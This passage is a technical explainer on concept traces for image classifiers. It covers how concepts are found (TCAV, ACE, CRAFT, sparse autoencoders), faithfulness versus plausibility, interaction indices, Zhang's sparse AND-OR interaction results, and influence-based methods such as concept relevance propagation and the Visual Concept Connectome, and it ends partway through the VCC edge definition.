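# Concept Traces: Explaining a Classifier's Prediction by How Its Concepts Combine, and Whether the Explanation Is Faithful

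## What is a concept trace, and what would make one faithful?

A concept trace explains how a neural network reached its prediction for one input. It is a chain or graph that researchers compute from the numbers inside the network. It runs from simple patterns, such as a colour or a curve, to the predicted class, and its links show which patterns contributed to which. Concept traces belong to interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. This effort is necessary because engineers specify how a network learns, but the training process determines what it learns. Most work on concept traces concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

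An image classifier receives a photograph, such as one of a school bus, as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. The final layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A last step turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

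Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give a trace for such a photograph in *FaCT*. They designed the FaCT classifier, short for "Faithful Concept Traces", so that its logits break down into concepts. A concept is a recurring pattern that the network represents internally, and its concept activation measures how strongly the pattern is present in a given layer for a given input. The graph for the school bus has nodes for the concepts "yellow" and "curve" in an early layer and "wheel" in a late one. An edge measures how much one concept contributes to a later concept or to the logit. For example, "yellow" supplies 4.3% of the school bus logit, and "curve" supplies 2.9% of the activation of "wheel".

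Those percentages are shares of different totals. The full graph has far more nodes than a printed figure can hold, since other early concepts must supply the remaining 97.1% of "wheel". The early layer's concepts together account for the whole logit, and so do the late layer's. The 4.3% is therefore not added to the share from "wheel", because "yellow" contributes to the logit through the later layers. The method produces directions among the activations, with a number for each, and a person names one of them "wheel" after looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

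### How a trace differs from other explanations

A heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, colours each pixel by its importance to the output. It shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap marked a region of the picture but didn't explain the mistake. Their method, CRAFT, attributed the error mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", both typical of photographs that contain shovels.

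A ranked list of concepts from a single layer identifies which concepts matter, but not how they arose. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presented such lists, produced with a method named ACE. For the class "police van", the important concepts included the tyre and the police logo. The list does not show which earlier patterns produced the tyre, or whether the tyre matters without the logo. To learn something about how the concepts combine, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. The arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes, which the ranking alone could not show. The edges of a trace propose which earlier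 patterns produced the tyre.

A trace also differs from a chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes as it reasons toward an answer. Researchers instead compute a trace from activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

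### Where the concepts come from

Many single neurons, the individual entries in a layer's activations, would make poor nodes for a trace because they respond to several different things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds strongly to circular and to square shapes, and weakly to triangles and to blue objects. No useful name would fit such a node. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and a readout along one feature's direction also picks up the features that overlap with it. They add another possible cause, which is that the features have perpendicular directions that do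 not line up with the neurons. In both cases it makes sense to look for patterns across many neurons at once. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report evidence that a combination of filters, the rough equivalent of neurons in a convolutional image network, represents a concept better than one filter does.

The methods in later sections find such patterns in four ways. The oldest starts from a person's idea of the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of a concept, such as striped things, along with random pictures. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept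 activation vectors), then measures how the logit *h* of a class such as "zebra" changes with a small step along *v*. This is the directional derivative ∇*h* · *v*, with the gradient taken with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive.

TCAV assumes that the analyst has thought of the right concept and that a single direction captures it. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Lee and colleagues relay a warning about probes, which are similar to the linear classifiers in TCAV. Researchers train a probe separately from the network, so it may detect a property that correlates with the activations but that the network never uses.

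ACE uses clustering to find concepts without labelled examples. It cuts images of one class into segments at three resolutions, from 15 segments per image to 80, resizes each segment to fill the network's input, and records the activations it produces at a chosen layer. ACE then clusters segments with similar activations, discards outliers, treats each cluster as a concept, and ranks the concepts by TCAV score. The method assumes that the closer two segments' activations are, the more alike the segments look. Fel and colleagues object that a segment can belong to only one cluster, that the user has to pick the layer, and that removing outliers may lose information.

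CRAFT is based on matrix factorisation, which allows one piece of an image to contain several concepts. Fel and colleagues stack the activations of many image crops into a matrix *A*, with one row per crop, and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices, *A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ. The columns of *W* are the concept directions, and each row of *U* records how much of each concept a crop contains. No entry in *U* or *W* can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. This constraint suits layers whose activations are never negative, but it prevents the factorisation from representing a concept that cancels another. The researcher also has to choose the number of concepts in advance.

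A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations *x* as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes *z* = *g*(*Wx* + *b*), where *g* sets most entries of *z* to zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activations as *Dz* + *b*′. The columns of *D* are the dictionary, and the nonzero entries of *z* are the concept activations. FaCT's dictionaries hold 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and at most 64 can be active at each image position.

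Autoencoders assume more than sparsity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that they also implicitly assume concepts are directions, and Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that the details depend on the choice of *g*. The ReLU and JumpReLU variants, which switch a feature on once its input passes a threshold, can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. The TopK variant, which keeps the *k* largest entries and which FaCT uses, needs concepts to differ in angle and to occupy the same number of dimensions. Real concepts can violate this last condition. Earlier work on language models found the days of the week laid out in a two-dimensional plane, while other concepts need just one direction. In Hindupur and colleagues' experiments, different autoencoders recovered different concepts, so the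 nodes of a trace depend partly on the tool that found them. Good scores on the usual evaluations provide limited reassurance, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The ski-pants account of the shovel error is easy to believe, which is a reason to be careful with it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the property of being convincing regardless of whether the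 explanation is faithful or the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that the model didn't use.

Because people name the nodes in a concept trace, it is easy to confuse whether a concept makes sense to people with whether the classifier uses it. In a study of ACE, 30 participants picked the odd image out of a set correctly 99% of the time, and on average 56% of them chose the same word, or a synonym, for a given concept. The clusters are clearly coherent to people. Ghorbani and colleagues tested separately whether the classifier relies on them, by adding and removing concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a measure of faithfulness altogether, because people who could judge it would already understand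 the model and would not need the explanation.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

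They also advise against a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is an approximation, so it will always differ from the model on some input, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. No agreed measure of faithfulness has emerged since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the available tests as proxies that make different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

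### Four claims behind a trace

Part of the trouble is that a person who presents a trace may be claiming any of four things:

1. **Representation:** the network really represents the concepts at the nodes.
2. **Sum:** the contributions add up to the output.
3. **Intervention:** a deliberate change to a concept has the effect on the output that the trace implies.
4. **Mechanism:** the steps in the trace are the network's own steps.

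Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about individual features. The weakest claims are only that a feature is present in the activations, and the strongest explain the computation. Claims near the top of the scale require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes as a result.

The four differ in an imaginary classifier whose late layer represents two concepts, "yellow" (*y*) and "wheel" (*w*), with activations between 0 and 1. The school bus logit is 4 when both activations are 1, and 0 when either is 0. Both are 1 for the photograph in question.

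Suppose a researcher scores each concept by removing it and recording how much the logit falls. Removing "yellow" takes the logit from 4 to 0, so "yellow" scores 4, and "wheel" scores 4 for the same reason. The representation claim holds because the classifier represents both concepts, but the sum claim fails because their scores total 8, twice the logit.

The researcher now divides the logit evenly, giving each concept 2, so the scores sum exactly to the logit. If "yellow" really added 2, removing it would lower the logit to 2, but the logit drops to 0. The sum claim holds but the intervention claim fails, because the concepts work jointly (see the next section). Jacovi and Goldberg point out that methods that assign importance scores to parts of an input assume the parts contribute independently, and the same assumption fails here for concepts.

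A better trace gives a rule instead of separate shares. The rule adds the two activations, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies by 4, which gives 4 · max(0, *y* + *w* − 1). But suppose the network first computes how much of the "wheel" signal the absence of yellow cancels, min(*w*, 1 − *y*), then subtracts that amount from *w* and multiplies the remainder by 4. The two procedures give the same logit for every pair of activations (for example, 2 when *y* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.7), so every edit to "yellow" or "wheel" will have the effect the trace implies. The intervention claim therefore holds for both concepts, but the mechanism claim fails because the trace contains a sum that the network never computes and omits the cancelling step that it does perform.

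Only measuring or editing the intermediate value could reveal the difference. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, and these two procedures are a counterexample.

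## What does it mean for concepts to interact?

In the imaginary classifier above, neither "yellow" nor "wheel" raised the school bus logit without the other. Most people would say that the two concepts interact. In this sense, an interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two or more concepts and the sum of their separate effects. In a weaker sense, a concept interacts with a later one by contributing to it, as "curve" does to "wheel" in the FaCT graph. It is clearer to call the weaker kind a contribution and keep "interaction" for the stronger kind.

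Edges show how much each concept contributes, but readers can easily mistake these contributions for interactions. Arrows from "yellow" and "wheel" to "school bus" would appear whether the classifier detects yellow things with wheels or each concept raises the score separately. In the second case, a lemon would also raise the school bus score.

### Three classifiers with the same shares

Let *w* be 1 when "wheel" is present and 0 when it is absent, and define *y* the same way for "yellow". Three classifiers compute the school bus logit *f*(*w*, *y*). The first computes 2*w* + 2*y*, so each concept adds 2 whether or not the other is present. The second computes 4*wy*, which is 4 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The third computes 4 max(*w*, *y*), which is 4 when at least one concept is present and 0 otherwise. All three give a logit of 4 to a photograph that contains both.

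A common way to divide up that 4 is the Shapley value, from game theory. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes it as an average over orderings. If concepts are added one at a time, starting from none, a concept's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. In the first classifier, "wheel" adds 2 whether it is added first or second. In the second, it adds 0 if it is first and 4 if it is second, for an average of 2. In the third, it adds 4 if it is first and 0 if it is second, which also averages 2. Both concepts therefore have a Shapley value of 2 in all three classifiers.

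The difference between the classifiers shows up in a quantity that uses all four combinations of the concepts:

*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)

The interaction between "yellow" and "wheel" is the effect of adding "yellow" when "wheel" is present, minus its effect when "wheel" is absent. A positive value means the concepts strengthen each other, and a negative value means they are partly redundant.

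| | 2*w* + 2*y* | 4*wy* | 4 max(*w*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with both concepts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values of *w* and *y* | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Logit after deleting one concept | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | no unique value |

The last row gives another popular score, a concept's activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes with it. For 4*wy*, the rate with respect to *w* is 4*y*, which is 4 here, so each concept scores 4. Removing each concept in turn gave the same scores in the previous section, and in both cases they add up to more than the logit. The function 4 max(*w*, *y*) has a kink where *w* and *y* are equal, so it has no unique gradient there.

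Suppose each classifier's trace has one edge from "wheel" to the logit and one from "yellow". If the edges hold Shapley values, the three traces are identical, and reading 2 as the effect of deleting a concept is correct only for the first classifier. Gradient edges separate the first two classifiers, but they can't identify an interaction. A fourth classifier that computes 4*w* + 4*y* − 4 has the same logit of 4 and the same gradient edges of 4 and 4 as 4*wy*, but its concepts don't interact. Deleting both concepts would distinguish the two, since the logit falls to 0 for 4*wy* and to −4 for the fourth classifier.

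Adding layers doesn't remove the ambiguity. The network might compute *wy* in an intermediate layer, and a person might name that node "yellow wheels". The reader could then learn of the interaction from the name, but the two edges into the node would be as ambiguous as before. An interaction involves at least three nodes, the two sources and the node they jointly affect, and an edge joins only two. To show an interaction, a trace needs a number for the pair of sources or a formula for how the later node combines them.

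### Interactions among more than two concepts

A third concept, such as "window", complicates the calculation, because the interaction between "wheel" and "yellow" may depend on whether "window" is present. Let *F*(*T*) be the output when only the concepts in the set *T* are present. The interaction within a set *S*, given that the concepts in a separate set *T* are already present, is

Δ(*S*; *T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*W*|) *F*(*W* ∪ *T*), summed over all subsets *W* of *S*.

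For a pair, this is the four-term difference above. Three widely used indices differ mainly in which background sets *T* they include. Below, *n* is the total number of concepts, and *s* and *t* are the sizes of *S* and *T*.

**The Harsanyi interaction**, also called the Harsanyi dividend, uses an empty background:

*I*(*S*) = Δ(*S*; ∅) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) *F*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*.

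With Harsanyi interactions, the effects add up for every combination of concepts. For any set *S*, the output *F*(*S*) equals *F*(∅) plus the Harsanyi interactions *I* of all the non-empty subsets of *S*. These subsets include single concepts, so *I* also gives each concept's effect on its own.

**The Shapley interaction index** averages over backgrounds:

Σ [*t*! (*n* − *t* − *s*)! / (*n* − *s* + 1)!] Δ(*S*; *T*), summed over all sets *T* of the other concepts.

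For a pair of concepts, the Shapley interaction index is the Shapley value one concept would have if the other were always present, minus the value it would have if the other were always absent. The index treats interchangeable concepts alike, and it is zero for any pair that includes a concept that always adds the same amount. Its values do not necessarily sum to the classifier's output.

**The Shapley-Taylor index**, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, restores the sum. The analyst chooses a maximum size *k*. A set smaller than *k* receives its Harsanyi interaction, and a set of size *k* receives

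(*k*/*n*) Σ Δ(*S*; *T*) / C(*n* − 1, *t*), summed over all sets *T* of the other concepts,

where C(*n* − 1, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* items from *n* − 1. The values for all sets up to size *k* sum to *F*(*N*) − *F*(∅), where *N* contains every concept. Interactions larger than *k* end up spread over the sets of size *k*. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that no other index satisfies their five axioms, which include this sum.

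The three indices agree on the pair's interaction when there are only two concepts, giving 0, 4 and −4 for the three classifiers respectively, but they can disagree sharply when there are three. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the two Shapley-based indices on two functions of three concepts. In the first, each concept adds 1 and all three together add a further *c*. The second is a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two concepts are present.

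| | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *c* *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 for each pair, *c* for the triple | 1 for each pair, −2 for the triple |
| Shapley interaction | *c*/2 for each pair, *c* for the triple | 0 for each pair, −2 for the triple |
| Shapley-Taylor, *k* = 2 | *c*/3 for each pair | 1/3 for each pair |

The Shapley interaction index inflates the first function, whose pairwise interactions alone add up to 3*c*/2. For the majority vote, it gives every pair an interaction of 0, even though the vote depends entirely on combinations. "Wheel" and "yellow" have an interaction of 1 when "window" is absent, because a majority then requires both, and −1 when "window" is present, because either is then enough. The index averages these to 0. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which index produced it and which other concepts were present.

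Harsanyi interactions also explain why the Shapley values in the first example were identical. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) notes that a Shapley value divides each Harsanyi interaction equally among its members. For 4*wy*, the only interaction is 4 for the pair, and each concept receives half. For 4 max(*w*, *y*), each concept has 4 of its own and receives half of −4. Both calculations give 2, so the Shapley values can't distinguish the two functions.

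Real models show both kinds of interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a convolutional network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence saying that fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction capturing the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the score. In a model that predicts house prices, by contrast, most influential pairs of features were substitutes, probably because the features were correlated.

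Redundancy also affects which parts of an image an explanation selects. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) started with fully masked images and uncovered patches in order of importance. When the ranking took interactions into account, a vision transformer classified 90% of the images correctly with only 4% of the patches visible. When patches were ranked by Shapley value, it classified only 25% correctly, because patches that rank highly individually may carry overlapping information. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which at each step picks the patch that most raises the classifier's confidence, and this is nearly what the test measures. Still, the gap shows that ranking patches by their separate contributions can be a poor way to find a good combination.

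### The sparse AND-OR programme

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied the Harsanyi interaction extensively. The group claims that a trained network's output for an input reduces to a few AND and OR relationships between parts of that input, and that the network encodes these relationships as basic inference patterns. The parts are image patches, words or pieces of a 3D object, so the interactions are between parts of the input, not concepts in a hidden layer. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, call each interaction a "concept". Their example is the phrase "green hand", whose two words together push a language model towards the meaning "beginner".

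Researchers first choose about ten parts of the input. They run the network on every combination of visible and masked parts, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs for ten parts. For each run, they usually record the log odds of the correct class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. They then use the Harsanyi formula to turn the 1,024 outputs into effects for sets of parts. Each effect is an AND interaction because it counts only when all the parts in its set are visible. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a dog's nose, tongue and cheek, which together form a snout. Masking any one of them removes the snout's contribution.

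An OR interaction counts when at least one part in its set is visible, such as either of two spotted regions of a dog's coat. To find both kinds, the researchers split the output *v* for each masked input into *v*/2 + γ and *v*/2 − γ. They compute AND effects from the first component with the Harsanyi formula. From the second, *v*_or, they compute the OR effects:

*I*_or(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) *v*_or(*N* ∖ *T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*.

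Here *N* ∖ *T* means that every part except those in *T* is visible. The researchers choose a value of γ for each masked input to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects.

Adding OR can make the result look much simpler. With AND alone, 4 max(*w*, *y*) needs three effects (4, 4 and −4), but with OR it needs only one effect of 4. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise sky, the AND description has 1,023 nonzero effects of equal size, while the OR description has one. The number of interactions therefore depends on the operators used to describe the network as well as on the network itself.

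Li and Zhang looked for these interactions in networks trained on small tabular datasets, handwritten digits, faces and 3D objects. They called an interaction salient if it was more than 5% as strong as the strongest one for that input, and found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, similarly reported that 80% to 95% of interactions had effects close to zero.

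*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), the group's most recent account, extends the result to newer and larger models. It tests image classifiers, a classifier of 3D objects, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models and didn't change much with model size. Zhang, Ren and Lou then used only the 100 strongest interactions for each input to predict the network's output on every masked version, with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. For an image with ten parts that can be masked, 100 effects and a constant reproduced 1,024 outputs almost exactly.

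### Why there might be so few interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to prove that sparsity should be common. Their proof concerns AND interactions and considers the average output when *m* of the *n* input parts are visible, measured relative to the output when all of them are masked. Call this average *ū*(*m*). The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. No interaction involves more than *M* parts.
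2. *ū*(*m*) never falls as *m* increases, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more.
3. Confidence doesn't collapse when parts are hidden. Formally, *ū*(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)^*p* *ū*(*m*) whenever *m*′ ≤ *m*, for some positive constant *p*. If *p* is 1, a network that sees half of the parts keeps at least half of its average confidence.

The averages *ū*(*m*) are weighted sums of the total effects at each order (the number of parts in an interaction), so limits on the averages also limit the totals. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that the total for each order grows at most roughly as *n*^(*p*+δ), where δ is a correction term. A limited total can't contain many large effects unless positive and negative ones cancel. They divide the total by τ, the threshold for salience, and by η, the fraction of the effects that survives cancellation, to get an upper bound on the number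 of salient interactions. This bound grows much more slowly than the number of possible interactions as long as η isn't tiny.

They checked the assumptions on three language models with 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. The second assumption held for about 85% to 90% of the sentences, and *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, about 29, 51 and 30 were salient on average in the three models, compared with calculated bounds of about 198, 293 and 184. With *M* set to 9, the first assumption excluded only the interaction that involves all ten words. Sentences that violated the second assumption had more salient interactions, but still only 43 to 80 on average. Sparsity evidently extends beyond the cases that the theorem covers, so the theorem can't fully explain it.

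Zhang and colleagues later dropped the first assumption and replaced the third with a limit on how abruptly the average output can change as parts become visible. Their new bound also depends on how much cancellation occurs, which they measured because they could not derive it. The fraction that survived cancellation averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. Other recent work by the group keeps the original conditions. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) applies them to generalisation, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) applies them to the fine-tuning of language models.

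Ren, Gao and colleagues list cases in which sparsity fails, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Every bit matters in that task, and seeing only part of the string gives no confidence in the answer. Random noise in the output also destroys sparsity. The formula for a set of ten parts combines 1,024 outputs, so the noise in the set's effect has 1,024 times the variance of the noise in one output. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes how the group counters this by estimating small noise terms and removing them before computing the interactions.

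### What the results establish

The appendix to Dhamdhere and colleagues' paper shows that any function of present and absent features breaks down into effects of this kind, so the exact match between a network and its interactions isn't evidence about the network. Someone could fill a table with 1,024 random numbers, one for each masked version of an image, and the Harsanyi formula would produce 1,024 effects that reproduce the table exactly. Only the sparsity is an empirical finding, because a random table would need nearly all of its effects.

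Even the sparsity depends partly on how the researchers look for it. The method searches for the split between AND and OR that minimizes the total effect size, and the 2026 version also tolerates small errors in the match. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this objective encourages sparsity, but say that whether the result is sparse remains an open question for each network. This seems right, since no choice of split could compress arbitrary outputs into a few effects. But the reported counts still depend on the threshold, tolerance and vocabulary as well as on the network.

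Li and Zhang tested whether their interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation" by checking whether they recurred, as they expected meaningful patterns to do. Lists of 30 to 100 frequent interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones in inputs of the same class. Two networks trained for the same task shared 50% to 95% of their salient interactions, with more overlap among the stronger ones, while randomly chosen sets usually overlapped by less than 5%. When an interaction appeared in several inputs of a class, it usually pushed the output in the same direction, with an average agreement above 0.8 (the minimum possible is 0.5). Interactions recurred less in networks trained on wrong labels or noisy inputs.

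Interactions also follow learning closely, which an arbitrary rewriting of the output would have no obvious reason to do. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with random starting weights mostly have interactions of medium order. Training first removes the medium- and high-order ones and later adds interactions of increasing order, around the time the network starts to overfit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two image classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset, more than 70% of the first-order effect in one network also appeared in the other, but only about 33% of the sixth-order effect did. However, these tests all come from Zhang's own group.

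Another objection is that the way researchers mask an input affects the interactions they measure. To hide a patch from a convolutional network, they have to replace it with something, such as zeros or an average colour. Sumiyasu and colleagues point out that the replacement can add a new feature as well as remove the old one. They avoid the problem in vision transformers by blocking attention to the hidden patches. Zhang's group fills the masked parts with fixed baseline values, which differ between types of data. In the 2026 experiments on images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and masked only among the ten with the strongest average activation. The other 15 blocks stayed visible, so even the "fully masked" image still contained much of the picture. The interactions therefore describe how the ten blocks combine when the other 15 are present, and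 choosing different blocks or baseline values could change them.

The most important limit for concept traces is that interactions depend only on outputs. For example, the two procedures at the end of the previous section both have a single AND interaction of 4 between "yellow" and "wheel", although only one contains a cancelling step. A good match can therefore support the claim that masking certain parts will have certain effects, but not that the network computes an AND. Likewise, agreement between two trained networks shows only that they respond to masking in similar ways.

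Zhang's group concedes much of this. Ren, Zhang and colleagues say that the network as a whole must behave as if it encoded the AND relationship, although no explicit neuron models it. They also warn that a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates a network's outputs, may match those outputs without using the same inference patterns, and they describe their own AND-OR model as a surrogate. They base their case for its faithfulness on sparsity and recurrence as well as the match. Zhang and colleagues see the lack of a specific neuron as a possible strength, because interactions, unlike individual neurons, transfer between networks. But they write that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" and that other representations are possible. Zhou and colleagues add that the interactions need not correspond to human concepts.

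The same formulas would work for the concepts inside a trace if researchers could switch those concepts on and off, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 64 concepts that can be active at one image position in FaCT have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Measuring only pairs takes far fewer runs. With everything else left in place, a researcher could run the network once unchanged, once without each of the 64 concepts, and once without each of the 2,016 pairs. Those 2,081 runs would give every pairwise interaction in that context, but they would miss any pair that interacts only when some third concept is absent, as "wheel" and "yellow" would in a classifier that accepts any one of three concepts.

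## How are concepts linked by measuring influence inside a trained network?

Measuring even pairwise interactions takes thousands of runs at one image position, and a trace covers many positions and layers. The methods in this section avoid this by considering one earlier concept and one later concept at a time. They take a trained classifier as it is and measure each link by sending the class score backwards, taking gradients or switching something off. The edges in the resulting graphs show the contributions of individual concepts, not interactions between them. Researchers have tested the nodes of these graphs more thoroughly than the edges.

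### Two forerunners from 2022

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built on an older heatmap technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. The older technique starts from the logit of one class and distributes it backwards through the network. Suppose unit *j* adds up its inputs, *z*ⱼ = Σ *z*ᵢⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of unit *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*. Each input receives a share of the relevance *R*ⱼ in proportion to what it added:

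*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The relevance of unit *i* is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units above it, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The relevance values of the pixels form a heatmap.

That heatmap mixes all the routes between the pixels and the logit. Concept relevance propagation separates them with a mask. At a chosen layer, the researcher keeps the relevance of one channel (the output of one filter across the image), sets the relevance of the other channels to zero, and continues the backward pass. This shows where in the image the channel mattered and how its relevance divides among the channels below. These divisions give the edges of a small graph. In VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they named "animal on branch" for a photograph of a bee-eater. Its relevance passed down to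 channels they named "wood (horizontal)", "brown, knobby", "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads".

They also found that a channel's activation alone is a poor guide to its contribution. Four channels in another VGG-16 network responded similarly to the buttons on laptops and remote controls, but the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop computer", while the channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

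A channel can also mean different things for different classes. One channel that helped the network recognise a safe by a watermark printed across the photograph also picked up a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and concluded that these channels helped the prediction but didn't decide it. A channel can therefore be highly relevant and still have little effect on the predicted class, because other evidence may be enough.

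Their user study tested explanations against a known answer. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced the prediction. With concept relevance propagation, participants were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered and 72.6% of the time when it did not. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants who saw heatmaps from integrated gradients performed at about chance level but reported the highest confidence. The study supports the heatmaps and example images for single concepts, but it did not test the links between concepts.

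CRAFT, the matrix-factorisation method that explained the "shovel" error, starts from a concept near the output, collects the images that activate it most strongly, and looks for sub-concepts in an earlier layer's activations for those images. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, point out that CRAFT can't measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the later concept. If most pictures of wheels also contain asphalt, "asphalt" could appear as a sub-concept of "wheel" even if the network doesn't use it to detect wheels.

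### The Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal and colleagues aimed to weight every such link. Their graph, the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC), describes a class rather than a single image. It needs about 50 images of the class and a user-chosen set of layers. A four-layer graph takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours.

VCC first divides each image into segments by grouping the network's activations at the highest chosen layer. It then subdivides each segment using the activations of the next layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the lowest layer. A standard measure of cluster separation determines the number of pieces. ACE instead segments images by colour before using the network, so the size of its segments doesn't depend on the layer it studies. In ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, VCC's average segment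 covered 4.2% of the image at the first of four layers and 47.9% at the last, while ACE's segments stayed at about 2%. Kowal and colleagues say they expected this growth by design, so it confirms that the procedure works as intended but provides little evidence about faithfulness.

The second step finds the nodes. VCC resizes the segments to the network's input size, blanks out everything outside them, and runs them through the network. It averages the activations over image positions, groups the averages into 25 clusters per layer, and drops clusters that contain too few images. VCC treats each remaining cluster as a concept and represents it by the cluster's centre.

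The third step computes the edges by extending TCAV, which measures how a class logit changes with a small step along a concept activation vector. VCC replaces the logit with a concept in a later layer. Let *a* be the activations of a segment at the earlier layer, *F* the part of the network between the two layers, *q* the centre of the later concept, and *v* the concept activation vector of the earlier one. For each segment *x* that belongs to the later concept, the sensitivity is

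*S*(*x*) = ∇‖*F*(*a*) − *q*‖ · *v*

where the gradient is with respect to *a*. The edge is the share of these segments for which the sensitivity is positive:

*e* = (number of segments with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of segments)

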